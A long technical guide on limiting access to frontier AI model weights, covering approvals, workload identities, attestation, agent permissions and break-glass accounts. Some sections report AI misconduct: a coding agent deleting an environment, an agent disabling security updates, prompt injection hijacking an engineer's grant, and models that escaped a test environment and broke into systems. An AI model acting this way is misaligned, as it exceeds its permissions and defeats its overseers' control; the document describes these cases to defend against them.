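TEAM requires the most work from its users, because AWS makes them responsible for testing and securing the code. Customers who would rather buy a finished product can choose one from AWS's partners that integrates with its login service.

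### How much a second account adds

Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of taking over any particular account. If the attacker needs two particular accounts and the takeovers are independent, the chance of getting both is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%. Two-party approval appears to cut the risk by a factor of 50.

The general formula is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). The last term equals 2% only if the two failures are independent, and for two colleagues they usually aren't. Both may run the same vulnerable software on laptops that the same administrator manages. A helpdesk worker who can reset one login can probably reset the other. An attacker who controls the engineer's account can also use it to send the approver a convincing message. If compromising the first account raises the chance of compromising the second to 30%, the combined chance is 0.6%, 15 times the original estimate.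 If one flaw always exposes both accounts, the combined chance is 2%, the same as with one account.

An attacker using a trusted colleague's stolen account may be able to get an honest approval just by giving a plausible reason, without stealing the approver's account.

The 0.04% also applies only if the attacker needs one particular pair of accounts. If 20 eligible people can all approve one another's requests, any two stolen accounts are enough. Even with independent failures, the chance that the attacker takes over at least two of the 20 is about 6%, compared with 33% for at least one. Restricting approval to three other people who can't make requests themselves lowers the 6% to about 2%, because the attacker then needs one requester's account and one approver's.

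A developer can make approvers less likely to fail together. They can use laptops managed by different administrators, and the developer can require two people to reset an approver's login. Approvers can also call the requester about anything unusual, using a phone number that isn't in the request. These measures seem more useful than adding a third approver with the same kind of laptop and the same helpdesk.

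### Approval by habit and approval by rank

An approver who receives thirty similar requests a week, all genuine, will eventually stop reading them, but the log will still show that a second person approved every grant. PAM can require approvers to write their own reason, which slows them down a little, but they can paste the same sentence each time.

A developer can test whether approvers are attentive by occasionally sending false requests that they should refuse, such as one for a model the requester doesn't work on. If approvers accept most of these, approval gives little protection. The developer can also track how often approvers refuse requests or ask questions. A year without a refusal might mean that all the requests were good, but it is a reason to run the test. Reducing the number of routine requests should also help, by giving approvers more time for the rest.

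A junior engineer may feel unable to refuse a request from the head of research, who would then effectively control both approvals. The rules should therefore prevent anyone who reports to the requester, directly or through other managers, from approving the request. TEAM lets a developer put requesters and approvers in separate groups, but AWS also accepts approval by members of the same group. Neither PIM nor TEAM lets people approve their own requests, but this doesn't help if the requester can choose the approver or add a friend to the approvers' group.

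### Renewing without end

An engineer who renews a 24-hour grant every day has as much access as one with permanent read access. Each renewal may look reasonable because the approver sees that someone approved the same request the day before.

The software should treat a renewal as a new request, with a new reason and a new approval. After three or four renewals in a row, it should send the request to someone who hasn't approved it before. Repeated renewals often mean that a task needs a better solution, such as a tool that runs the analysis without giving the engineer the weights. They also show up in the account-hours measure from the previous section, because a continuously renewed grant adds 168 hours a week.

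Eligibility should expire as well. An engineer who finishes a project in March shouldn't still be able to request its weights in December. PIM can put an end date on eligibility. The default was one year when AWS tested it, which seems long for people who move between models every few months.

### Access that outlasts the grant

A session's credentials can keep working after the tool removes the permission behind them. In an example from an AWS article, a company uses PIM to control access to AWS and limits each activation to one hour. After that hour, the user can keep access to applications for up to another hour. A session opened at the end of that second hour lasts another full hour, so a one-hour activation can allow three hours of access. Even specialists can miscalculate this total, and AWS had to correct this part of the article in June 2025.

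Longer session settings widen the gap. AWS sets these sessions to one hour by default but allows up to 12. AWS's *Session duration considerations for using identity sources* describes a combination of settings that lets a command-line session last 32 hours. Google Cloud doesn't remove access instantly either, because permission changes take time to spread through its systems.

A developer should treat the sum of the grant's length, the removal delay and the longest session as the real limit on access. Keeping sessions at the one-hour minimum reduces that total. On Azure, the temporary role shouldn't include permission to read the storage account's key, because a link signed with that key would still work after the grant ends.

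In an emergency, removing the engineer's role may be too slow. On AWS, an administrator can add a deny rule that rejects all credentials issued before a chosen time. Disabling the encryption key is broader because it also stops inference servers from loading the weights. The security team can test ordinary expiry by opening a session just before a grant ends and trying to read a harmless file every few minutes until the attempt fails.

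### Attacks on the access tool

BeyondTrust sells software for managing privileged access and for controlling computers remotely to provide technical support. In December 2024, attackers used its remote-support service to reach the US Treasury.

The Hacker News' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025) reports BeyondTrust's findings on how attackers gained access to 17 customers' systems. The attackers used a previously unknown flaw in another company's application to enter a system in one of BeyondTrust's AWS accounts. There they obtained an infrastructure key, a credential for running the service, that worked on a separate AWS account hosting the remote-support systems. They used the key to reset passwords inside the remote-support application, which let them into the customers' systems. Keeping the two AWS accounts separate didn't protect these customers, because a credential for the second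 account was available in the first.

BeyondTrust noticed odd activity on 2 December and revoked the key three days later, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Fortune's *Computers of senior US Treasury leaders accessed in hack* (2025) reported that investigators had found roughly 100 compromised government computers, including those of senior officials. The attackers took unclassified files such as policy drafts and travel plans but didn't get into the email system or classified systems. US officials blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state, and China denied it.

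The attackers took data from the hard drives of machines that the support tool could reach. Stronger logins for Treasury employees wouldn't have stopped them, because they used the supplier's key. An approval system for model weights has similar power over other people's access, although the support tool wasn't one.

In February 2026, BeyondTrust disclosed another serious flaw in its remote-support software and older versions of its privileged-access product. An outside researcher had found this one and reported it privately, according to Help Net Security's *BeyondTrust fixes easy-to-exploit pre-auth RCE vulnerability*. But attackers were exploiting it within a week of the announcement. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found that attackers needed no login and could gain control of the sessions the tool managed. It counted more than 16,400 vulnerable systems exposed to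 the internet.

AWS's *Issue with Temporary elevated access management (TEAM)* (2025) reports that a flaw in TEAM, which is AWS sample code, let a user alter a valid request and fake its approval. An eligible insider could therefore have obtained access without a second person's approval. AWS fixed the flaw in version 1.2.2, but customers run their own copies, so each had to install the update.

Fast updates help, and Unit 42 recommends keeping the administration pages of such tools on internal networks so that outsiders can't reach the next flaw. AWS advises giving TEAM an account with no unrelated workloads and very few administrators. A developer can also limit the damage from a captured tool with deny rules that the tool can't edit, so that it can grant only the roles those rules allow. On AWS, the tool shouldn't control both the bucket and the key. A separate system should keep its own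 record of approvals and raise an alarm when somebody gains access without one. That alarm could have caught a faked approval in TEAM, provided the approver's confirmation reached the separate system directly.

### Delay to research

Researchers object that approvals slow them down, and the total delay depends on how often they need the raw weights. Suppose they wait 20 minutes for an answer to each request. At five requests a week, as in the earlier example, the whole group waits less than two hours in total. If 100 researchers each open weights twice a day, they make 1,000 requests in a working week and wait 333 hours, about the weekly hours of eight full-time employees. Approvers who spend two minutes on each request would need another 33 hours, and at that volume they would probably approve by habit.

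A slow approval can delay a researcher by much more than 20 minutes. PIM and PAM give approvers up to 24 hours to respond to an immediate request, after which it lapses and the researcher has to submit a new one. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published how long its employees wait, so there is no good public figure for the delay at a frontier developer.

People can avoid some of the delay by requesting access through PAM up to seven days before they need it, which suits planned experiments. The marketing software company Emarsys requires a colleague or manager to approve access during business hours but gives on-call staff full access without approval (*Privileged Access Management (PAM)*). This is a reasonable way to keep an ordinary website running, but with model weights, an attacker would know when to strike. A developer should instead have an approver on call and keep emergency accounts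 for when nobody answers.

The objection is strongest against requiring approval for every experiment a researcher runs inside a controlled environment. If the environment limits outbound data and logs each read, a developer could reasonably approve a researcher to work there for a full day and require separate approval for each download. Researchers who rarely need a copy outside the environment would then lose little time, and approvers would receive few enough download requests to review each one carefully.

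## Access for training jobs, inference servers and AI agents

A 20-minute wait for approval is acceptable for an engineer but often too long for a training job. The training of Llama 3 405B, for example, was interrupted about 460 times in 54 days. If each restart had waited 20 minutes for someone to approve reading the last checkpoint, thousands of processors would have been idle for more than six days in total. Inference servers also start at all hours, whenever traffic rises or a machine breaks. An approver would learn little from these automated requests, because the stated reason is the same every time.

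Once a developer's engineers must request access to model weights when they need it, programs hold much of the standing access that remains. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) explains that weights have almost no use offline, whereas the owner of a cryptocurrency wallet can disconnect it from the internet. A developer can still limit which files each program reads, on which machines and for how long.

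### One identity per job

If each training job has its own workload identity, the security team can tell which job read an unreleased model and stop only that job. The deployment software can also delete the identity when the job ends, so the job's access ends too. A single shared identity is easier to set up, but if 200 jobs use it, the team can't tell from the log which one read the model, and blocking the identity stops all 200.

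Each job needs a way to prove its identity. A password saved in a file works, but anyone who copies the file can use the password elsewhere. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists an alternative called SPIFFE, a framework for giving programs cryptographic identities. SPIRE, software that implements SPIFFE, checks which program is requesting an identity and which machine it is running on, then issues a certificate that soon expires.

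The certificate service has to work whenever a job starts, and somebody has to rewrite old scripts that rely on saved passwords. Separate identities also don't protect a job from malicious code in its own software libraries, and an attacker who controls the certificate service can pose as any job.

### One model per identity

Separate identities achieve little if all of them can read every model. An inference server needs only read access to the final weights of the model it serves. A training job needs read and write access to its own checkpoint folder, and read access to any earlier checkpoint it starts from.

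Some jobs use more than one model. An evaluation may compare ten models, and a job that trains a small model to imitate a large one needs the large one's answers. Both jobs can usually call the models through the ordinary interface instead of opening the weight files, although that is slower to set up and may not expose the internal data a researcher wants. If one server runs two models to save money, its identity needs access to both models' weights.

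The restriction stops an attacker who takes over a server from reaching other models, but it doesn't protect the model on that server, which may be the attacker's target.

### Approving the deployment

A second person can approve a program before it runs instead of approving each time it reads the weights. The approver authorises a written record that names the model, the workload identity, the maximum number of servers and an end date. The record also identifies the software by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The deployment system can then start and restart servers within those limits without further approval.

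This gives the approver something worth examining, such as why a new software version needs network access that the old one didn't. But every update needs a new approval, and a team that releases five versions a day would make 25 requests in a working week. The developer can reduce that number by keeping billing, web pages and other frequently changed code on separate machines, under identities that can't read weights. Then only updates to the small program that loads and runs the model need the second person's approval.

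An approval can also become outdated. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by six cyber agencies from five countries, warns that when a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can keep using an old "allow" decision after circumstances have changed. The deployment system should check the approval record at every start, and the security team needs a way to shut down servers that are already running when it withdraws an approval. Anyone who can edit the record or control the deployment system can bypass the approver.

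### Releasing a key to a verified machine

With deployment approval alone, the developer trusts the deployment system to start the software that the second person approved. Remote attestation makes the machine prove it before receiving a decryption key:

1. As the machine starts, a security chip records a hash of each piece of software it loads.
2. The chip signs the record with a key that never leaves it, and the machine sends the result to the KMS or to a service in front of it.
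3. The KMS or service checks the signature and compares the hashes with an approved list.
4. If they match, the machine receives the data key in a form that only it can decrypt.

A thief who copies a server's credentials to a laptop can't get the key, because the laptop fails the check. The method works only if the developer encrypts the weights before uploading them.

An administrator of the machine may still be able to read the decrypted weights from its memory. OpenAI's 2024 essay proposed extending the check to graphics processors (GPUs), so that weights stay encrypted until they reach a GPU and only authorised GPUs can decrypt them. OpenAI said at the time that the technology was nascent and needed investment to reach the scale and speed that large models require. It also noted that the equivalent technology for ordinary processors had had vulnerabilities.

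Every software update changes the hashes, so servers won't start if the team forgets to update the approved list. The check also shows only which software the machine loaded. An approved server with a flaw that lets a user's prompt run commands will still pass, and will expose the weights to anyone who exploits the flaw.

### A service that decrypts for others

A developer can give permission to use the master key to one small service instead of hundreds of servers. A server asks the service for a model's data key. The service checks the server's identity and the deployment record, has the KMS unwrap the key, and returns it. The weights don't pass through the service, so it needs little bandwidth. It can also enforce rules that a key policy can't easily express, such as a limit on how many servers may receive one model's key in a day.

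If the service that unwraps model keys fails, no server can restart, so the developer has to run copies of it in several places. An attacker who compromises the service can unwrap the key to every model it handles, which is a good reason to give the most valuable models their own service. The attacker would still need the encrypted files, so the service shouldn't have permission to read the bucket that stores them.

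The service must also check who made the original request. If it trusts every request from the company's internal network, a program with no right to the weights can ask for the key and get it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with few privileges gets a trusted program to use its greater privileges for them.

### Restarting an inference fleet at night

Suppose 40 servers run a model with 225 GB of weights, and a power fault restarts 12 of them at 3 a.m. A developer that combines the methods above could restore them without waking anyone:

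1. The previous Tuesday, an engineer asked to deploy the model on up to 44 servers for 30 days, and a second person approved the request.
2. After the fault, the deployment system starts the approved software on the 12 machines.
3. Each machine proves to the decryption service which software it is running. The service checks the deployment record and returns the model's data key.
4. Each machine downloads the encrypted weights, which takes three minutes at 10 gigabits a second, and decrypts them.
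5. The machine deletes the data key and can't obtain it again until its next restart.

The decryption service would refuse a 45th server, a modified version of the software or an engineer's laptop. Any of those refusals should alert the security team, because a normal restart wouldn't cause one.

If 40 servers each restart twice a week and can obtain the key for ten minutes each time, they have 40 × 2 × 10 = 800 minutes of key access a week, or about 13 hours. With permanent permission, they would have 40 × 168 = 6,720 hours. But an attacker who controls a running server can copy the weights without the key, so the servers still need limits on outbound data.

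The 30-day limit could cause an outage. If the approval expires at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, running servers continue, but any that fail can't restart. Approvals should end on a weekday morning, and the owner should get a warning a week earlier. If the approved software itself fails, the deployment system can return to the previous version, as long as that version's approval is still valid. A new version needs the on-call approver or, if nobody answers, a break-glass account.

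### Whose permissions an AI agent uses

An AI agent is a program in which a model, usually a language model, chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. An engineering agent might repair a training script, restart the job and investigate why the new checkpoint performs badly. An inference server does the same few things every day, but nobody can list all of an agent's actions in advance.

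The easiest arrangement is to run the agent in the engineer's session, with all the engineer's permissions. Amazon had trouble with broad permissions in December 2025, when engineers used its coding agent, Kiro, to change a cloud service. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* describes a Financial Times report that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing the outage.

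Amazon disputes that AI was the cause. It blames a misconfigured role, which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool or manual action. It also says the interruption affected one cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions. Kiro requests authorisation by default, but according to Amazon the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Even by Amazon's account, the agent had permissions that nobody meant to make available. Amazon has since required peer review for production access. The Stack noted that the company didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

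An agent could reach model weights in the same way, though the outage didn't involve them. If an engineer has a two-hour grant to debug a checkpoint and asks an agent in the same session to fix an unrelated script, the agent can read the checkpoint too. An attacker can also hide instructions in bug reports or web pages that the agent may read while it works, a technique called prompt injection. If the agent follows them, the attacker can use the engineer's grant without stealing the engineer's account.

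An agent can also cause damage without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent tasked with maximizing a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving each agent its own identity and keys, with only the permissions its task needs. It also recommends keeping a register of agents and refusing access to any agent that isn't on it.

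However, a separate identity can create a confused deputy. In one of the directorate's scenarios, an agent that installs security patches can write to files across a company's devices. An insider outside the IT department asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes logs that the insider had no permission to delete.

A developer can prevent this by allowing an action only when both the agent and the person it is working for have permission. If an engineer may read models A and B, and the agent may read models B and C, the agent can read only B when working for that engineer. This rule requires a reliable record of which person each agent is working for, and Booth and colleagues propose linking agents to specific users to provide it.

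NIST's draft leaves open how to minimize an agent's permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. NIST asked for comments on the draft until April 2026, and *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reported more than 600 formal responses. Until a standard is settled, it seems sensible to start an agent with very few permissions and let it request more.

### Agents that request or approve access

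A developer can reasonably let an AI agent submit its own requests for access, because otherwise the engineer who starts the agent has to guess in advance everything it might need. Each request should name the agent and that engineer, and somebody other than the engineer should approve it. Agents can write plausible reasons for access quickly, so the developer should also limit how many requests each agent can have open.

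Under the directorate's guidance, agents must not change their own privileges. If an agent passes a task and its permissions to another agent without separate approval, the delegation needs an expiry time and a record of who gave what to whom. The directorate suggests that several agents approve moderately risky actions, and that a human also approve high-stakes ones. Reading a frontier model's secret weights is clearly a high-stakes action.

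Adding more agents as approvers probably provides less protection than adding people. If misleading text gets one agent to approve a request, it is likely to work on another agent built on the same model, with a chance that may be close to 100%. A person should therefore still make the decision to grant access.

The guidance also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out giving agents raw weights. By contrast, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that models will soon do most security work.

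A developer can get much of the benefit of agent access without giving agents the weight files. A tool inside the controlled environment could run an analysis on the weights and return only the result. The tool should offer a fixed set of analyses and limit the size of each result, because an agent that could run any code through it could extract the weights piece by piece. Researchers would lose some flexibility, and somebody would have to add each new analysis to the tool.

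### Tracing what an agent did

If an agent reads a checkpoint through an engineer's account, the log shows that the engineer read it. A reviewer can't tell whether the engineer intended the read, the agent chose to do it, or an attacker's hidden instruction caused it. The log should record the agent's own identity, the person who started the agent, the task, and the access grant the agent used.

Some agents start sub-agents to do part of a task. Each sub-agent needs its own identity and a record of which agent started it, so that a reviewer can trace a read of the weights from the sub-agent to the debugging agent that started it, and then to the engineer. If several agents share a key, the reviewer can't tell from the key which of them read the weights.

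Even a complete audit trail can be misleading, because an attacker who misuses a trusted agent leaves records that look legitimate. Reviewers therefore need to compare the agent's actions with its task, which is harder when agents produce very large logs. The directorate also recommends denying agents write access to logs so they can't alter the record of their actions.

When an engineer's grant ends, the agent using it and all its sub-agents should lose access too. This requires checking permission at each action, because an agent whose permission was checked only at the start could keep working overnight on a grant that expired in the afternoon.

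### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests escaped their test environment and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI says that by 23 July it had shut down all workloads using the family of research models involved and locked down their weights. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which received little traffic and which its earlier, urgent search had missed.

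OpenAI moved the checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original research locations. It also began rekeying them, which means replacing the encryption keys so that the old ones no longer open the files. Rekeying can't protect a copy that has already been decrypted. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the main research model and restricted researchers' access to it. OpenAI didn't say who could still open the model or how many people had been able to before.

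OpenAI also changed access for other research workloads. In early July, it had stopped giving new workloads a credential that many workloads shared. After the incident, it paused the frontier models' research-cluster runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided workload by workload which could resume. This review resembles deployment approval, although OpenAI introduced it after the workloads had started running.

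In August, OpenAI reported that it had reconfigured its research environment to reduce standing privileges and remove potentially vulnerable shared services. It didn't publish the number of privileges before or after, so outsiders can't tell what share of them it removed. It was also adding controls to stop workloads from changing their own network restrictions, and a common standard for monitoring identity and access across its research environments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists further control of access to model weights among the changes, but gives no details.

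On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it would require stronger weight protections and encryption for its more capable models. It applied these requirements to Astra, an upcoming model that had not been involved in the incident, and paused internal work on it that didn't yet comply.

While making these changes, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), a larger run didn't restart until 28 August. OpenAI was also rebuilding its network isolation, expanding monitoring and changing how it trained its models during those weeks, so its account doesn't show how much of the delay came from restricting access.

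## Break-glass accounts for emergencies

A developer that removes all standing access can lock itself out. Microsoft gives an example from Entra ID, its login service. A company makes all its top administrators eligible to activate their roles when needed, instead of letting them hold the roles permanently. It requires approval for each activation but names no approvers, so Entra defaults to using whichever administrators are active as approvers. But no administrator is active, so nobody can approve a request or correct the setting.

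Companies keep break-glass accounts for emergencies in which the normal way of getting access has failed. These accounts are awkward for model weights because each one is a permanent privilege that its holder can use without the approval everyone else needs.

### How the normal path fails

The login provider may go down, the approval tool may crash, or every approver may be asleep or on a plane. An administrator may also attach a deny rule that blocks everyone, including the person who would remove it. Several of these failures can happen at once because the systems depend on each other.

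Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 lasted about six hours. Engineers doing routine maintenance issued commands that cut communication between the company's data centres. The fault also disrupted the internal tools that staff used for daily operations, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), a conference talk from Facebook's parent company, Meta.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, had two outages in late 2025. On 18 November its network failed for about two hours and ten minutes, and on 5 December it stopped serving 28% of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes. Bad configuration changes started both. In *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare admits that its own security systems lengthened both outages by keeping staff from the tools they needed, but it doesn't say by how many minutes.

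Most customers were also locked out. Cloudflare's dashboard mostly worked in November, but its login page used Turnstile, the company's test for telling people from bots, and Turnstile was down (Cloudflare, 2025).

Before the outages, only a handful of Cloudflare's staff could use its emergency routes, which gave access to few tools. By May 2026 Cloudflare had built backup authorisation for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff had practised its emergency procedures in a drill that April. Wider access makes sense where delay is the main danger, but a developer with secret weights also has to worry about theft, so it should first decide what its emergency accounts need to do.

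### Repairing settings and reading weights

Most emergencies call for somebody to change a setting, and very few for a person to open the weights:

| Failure | What fixes it | Must a person read weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Login provider is down | Switching to a backup login | No |
| Approval tool is down | Restarting it or returning to an earlier version | No |
| Approvers don't answer | Appointing another approver | No |
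| A deny rule blocks everyone | Removing the rule | No |
| The serving copy of the weights is corrupt | Running a program that restores the backup | Only if the program fails |

A developer can set up two kinds of emergency account. A repair account can change login settings, fix the approval tool and remove deny rules, but has no permission to read weights. A reading account can decrypt and read one model's weights but can't change any settings.

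The separation is imperfect because Microsoft recommends giving emergency accounts the Global Administrator role. Someone with that role can also take control of every Azure subscription in the organisation and reach the weights from there in a few steps. A repair account therefore belongs in *R′*, the list of people who could make themselves readers.

The developer can still make those steps slow and easy to detect. A deny rule can stop the repair account from reading weights, so its user would first have to edit the rule, which sets off a second alarm. The account should not be able to change the limit on outbound data. On AWS, a separate emergency account for the encryption key, held by different people, makes theft harder still.

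The cloud companies disagree about how much power an emergency account needs. AWS's *How to plan your access model* tells customers to pick the AWS accounts where emergency access is essential, then the specific roles needed there. The blog post *Service Principal as a ‘Plan B’ emergency access break-glass account* (2025) defends using the Global Administrator role because it is hard to predict what will go wrong. That is a fair argument for giving the account broad power over login settings, but a poor one for giving it access to the weights, since the developer knows in advance that repairing a login doesn't require them.

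### Number of accounts and how they log in

Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts, in case one fails. Two repair accounts are enough for most developers. A reading account, if there is one, doesn't need a duplicate for each model.

The accounts must not depend on the systems they are meant to restore. Microsoft wants them to exist only in its cloud, with no link to an outside login provider, and to use a different login method from the one administrators normally use. It also tells customers to exempt them from login policies that could block them, such as a rule requiring a managed device. Microsoft separately requires staff to use a designated secure workstation, but the software may not enforce this for exempt accounts, so a thief with the credentials could log in from any laptop.

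AWS's *Emergency failover process* covers a narrower failure, an outage of Identity Center, AWS's own login service. An administrator switches on a direct connection between AWS and the company's login provider. Users ask to join an emergency group, for instance by email or Slack, and then log in through that provider. This doesn't work if the provider itself is down, so AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* calls for a separate process for each kind of failure. A developer on AWS therefore needs at least one login that bypasses the provider. On Google Cloud, a super administrator account that logs in to Google directly can serve the same purpose, but its holder can take control of the whole organisation, so it needs the same protection as Microsoft's accounts.

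### Splitting custody of the hardware key

Each break-glass account should require a physical security key and the key's PIN to log in. One group of custodians can open the safe that holds the key, another group can open the safe that holds the PIN, and nobody belongs to both. Logging in therefore requires two people to be present, which replaces the usual approval by a second person and still works when the approval software is down.

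Microsoft recommends keeping break-glass credentials in fireproof safes in separate locations. With two accounts, each building should hold the key and PIN for one account, in separate safes with different combinations. If each key were stored in a different building from its PIN, a fire in either building would disable both accounts.

Having more custodians makes it easier to reach the people needed in an emergency. Suppose each has a 90% chance of being reachable at night. With one key holder and one PIN holder, the chance of reaching both is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. With three of each, the chance of reaching at least one from each group is (1 − 0.1³)², or 99.8%. However, nine pairs could then collude, instead of one. The 99.8% also assumes that custodians are unreachable for unrelated reasons, which would not be true during a public holiday or a phone outage.

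### From the alarm to the written review

Any login to an emergency account should raise an alarm. Microsoft's sample rule searches the login records and alerts at the highest severity if it finds even one such login. The alarm should reach people who aren't custodians, by a route that works while the login system is down. *Service Principal as a ‘Plan B’* also recommends an independent check that the monitoring is running.

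An alarm may come too late to stop a theft. If the alert rule runs every five minutes, a thief could copy a 225 GB model before anyone is notified. Limits on outbound data have to protect the weights until then.

A time limit is harder to apply to a break-glass account than to an ordinary grant. Microsoft says the account's role should be permanently active and its credential should never expire, because an expired credential would be useless in an emergency. The developer can instead limit each session, say to an hour, and require the incident lead to approve any extension.

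Afterwards the custodians should register a new hardware key, delete the old one and choose a new PIN. Somebody also has to remove any permissions that the emergency account gave to other people, since those remain after it logs out. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* recommends changing credentials every 90 days even without an emergency, and immediately after staff changes. Replacement every 90 days seems less important for a hardware key, whose secret can't be copied, than for a password.

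A person who took no part in the emergency should then write the review. Microsoft asks reviewers to decide whether the account was used for a drill, used in a real emergency or misused, and to check each logged action against what the emergency required. For weights, the review should also explain why the normal access path failed, so that the same cause doesn't lead to a second emergency.

### A drill in 75 minutes

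Microsoft recommends drills at least every 90 days, and after relevant staff changes. This one tests a repair account against a faulty deny rule, using a test project that contains a harmless file in place of weights:

| Minute | Action | Pass if |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The drill leader applies a rule that blocks every engineer and the approval tool | An ordinary request for the file fails |
| 5 | The on-call engineer reports the failure and the incident lead declares an emergency | The lead can find the instructions without logging in |
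| 10 | The lead phones the custodians | A key holder and a PIN holder answer by minute 15 |
| 30 | The engineer logs in at the emergency workstation while both custodians watch | The key and PIN work, and two outsiders get the alarm by minute 35 |
| 40 | The engineer removes the faulty rule | The log shows no other change |
| 42 | The engineer tries to read the file from the repair account | The attempt fails and raises an alarm |
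| 45 | A colleague requests the file in the usual way | The approval tool grants access |
| 50 | The lead ends the emergency session | The next command from that session fails |
| 75 | The custodians lock away a new key and PIN | The old key no longer works |

The attempt to read the file has to come after the engineer removes the faulty rule. Before that, the rule would block the read anyway, so the attempt wouldn't test the repair account's own limits.

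A drill can fail for simple reasons, such as a disabled account or an alarm that nobody connected. Microsoft advises telling the security monitoring staff about a drill beforehand. This avoids a false emergency, but an attacker who knows the date could hide a real login among the expected ones, so the staff should still compare each action with the drill's script. Holding some drills at night or on weekends also helps, because custodians who answer within 15 minutes on a Tuesday morning may not do so then.

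### When exceptions become routine

Hospitals have long experience with emergency access, because a doctor may suddenly need the record of a patient outside their care. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital whose record system let staff override the normal rules. They found the overrides too frequent and too widespread to count as exceptions. The log was so large, and the stated reasons so uninformative, that nobody could feasibly check it for misuse. Some of the reasons, though, revealed ordinary work that the normal rules should have allowed.

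*From Legislation to Practice*, by Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, describes a Portuguese hospital that authorised 11 doctors to read genetic reports and showed everyone else a warning, which they could override by giving a reason. Over 15 weeks in 2009, people outside the group made 385 attempts to read the reports. They turned back at the warning in 177 cases (46%) and went ahead in 208 (54%), about twice a day. In half of the overrides, the person chose the ready-made reason that the matter was urgent. In another 18%, they said they should have been in the authorised group, which suggests that the list was wrong or that they thought it was. Their superiors received a weekly report of the overrides.

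The warning evidently deterred some people, but requiring only a click and a ready-made reason didn't keep emergency access rare. Opening two safes is a much larger obstacle. At an AI developer, the pressure to use emergency access will probably arise elsewhere, most likely when approvers are slow and a researcher has a deadline. An unanswered request should go to the next approver on call, and should count as an emergency only if a service is failing or somebody is attacking it. If staff use a repair account more than once or twice a year outside drills, the developer should fix the normal access process.

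Hospitals allow break-glass access because a patient may die while a doctor waits for approval. An AI developer loses some hours of work if a researcher has to wait until morning, so it can set a much stricter rule for reading weights.

### Letting in or locking out when systems fail

Cloudflare had to make a similar choice for its software after the outages. Its systems now "fail stale" where possible, meaning they keep using the last configuration that worked. Where they can't, engineers have decided case by case whether a system should fail open and let traffic through, or fail closed and block it. The bot-detection module fails open because letting some bots through does less harm than taking a customer's website offline.

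People's access to weights should fail closed, meaning that the approval tool should refuse a request if it can't reach an approver or check its rules. A tool that has to remove each permission itself may also leave one in place if it crashes before the grant ends. Writing an expiry time into the permission, as Google Cloud's tool does, avoids this.

Failing stale is better suited to inference servers. A server that has already loaded the weights can keep running while the approval records are unavailable, and locking it out would interrupt users without protecting the copy in its memory. The choice is harder for a server that restarts during an outage. The decryption service could keep accepting the most recent approval for, say, 12 hours, which would keep the model available through most outages. But during that time it might also accept an approval that the security team had withdrawn,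 so the team needs a separate way to disable the key.

### Whether a reading account should exist

Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson (2025) argue in *The Data Enclave Advantage* that no emergency account should hold permanent privileges. They propose accounts that can only request powerful access. Several people would have to approve the request, and the access would expire automatically after a very short time. The white paper promotes a design for temporary data access from the company AlienGiraffe AI.

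Their main example is weak. They blame a breach at Microsoft on an account with "exactly this type of elevated access", but they also describe it as an old test account that had gathered privileges over the years. A forgotten account is nearly the opposite of one whose key is kept in a safe and whose every use raises an alarm. Their proposal also needs a working approval system, and one of the emergencies to prepare for is that this system fails. Microsoft's advice to keep the role permanently active is better for repair accounts.

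Bistolfi and colleagues have the stronger case on emergency accounts that can read weights. One permanent reading account adds 168 account-hours a week, about 17 times the 10 hours of ordinary grants in the earlier example. Split custody makes those hours much harder to exploit, but the custodians are insiders too, and two of them could take the model without anyone else's approval. A developer without a reading account would use the repair account to restore the approval tool, then grant access in the usual way. In the drill, that took 45 minutes.

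A break-glass account is meant for emergencies that can't wait for the approval tool to be repaired. For example, a fault might be destroying the only good copy of a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train, on a day when the tool will be down until night. Someone who can read the weights could save them. But a backup in another region, with a restore program that has its own workload identity, handles the same disaster without giving any person access. It also covers a fire that destroys the first copy before anyone can respond.

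Most developers should probably do without an emergency account that can read the weights. A developer that finds in drills that it can't restore approvals quickly enough might keep one for a single model, with the account's permission to decrypt switched off until a custodian of the key's emergency account turns it on. Using the account would then take three people instead of two, which makes both theft and legitimate emergency use harder.

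## Access logs and access reviews

Even under strict access limits, some people can still reach the weights, including engineers with grants, administrators who can rewrite a bucket's rules, and custodians of a break-glass key. A log shows whether any of them has done so, and in an access review, someone decides whether each of them should keep that access. Logs also make reviews easier because they show the reviewer when each person last opened a model.

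### What the clouds record by default

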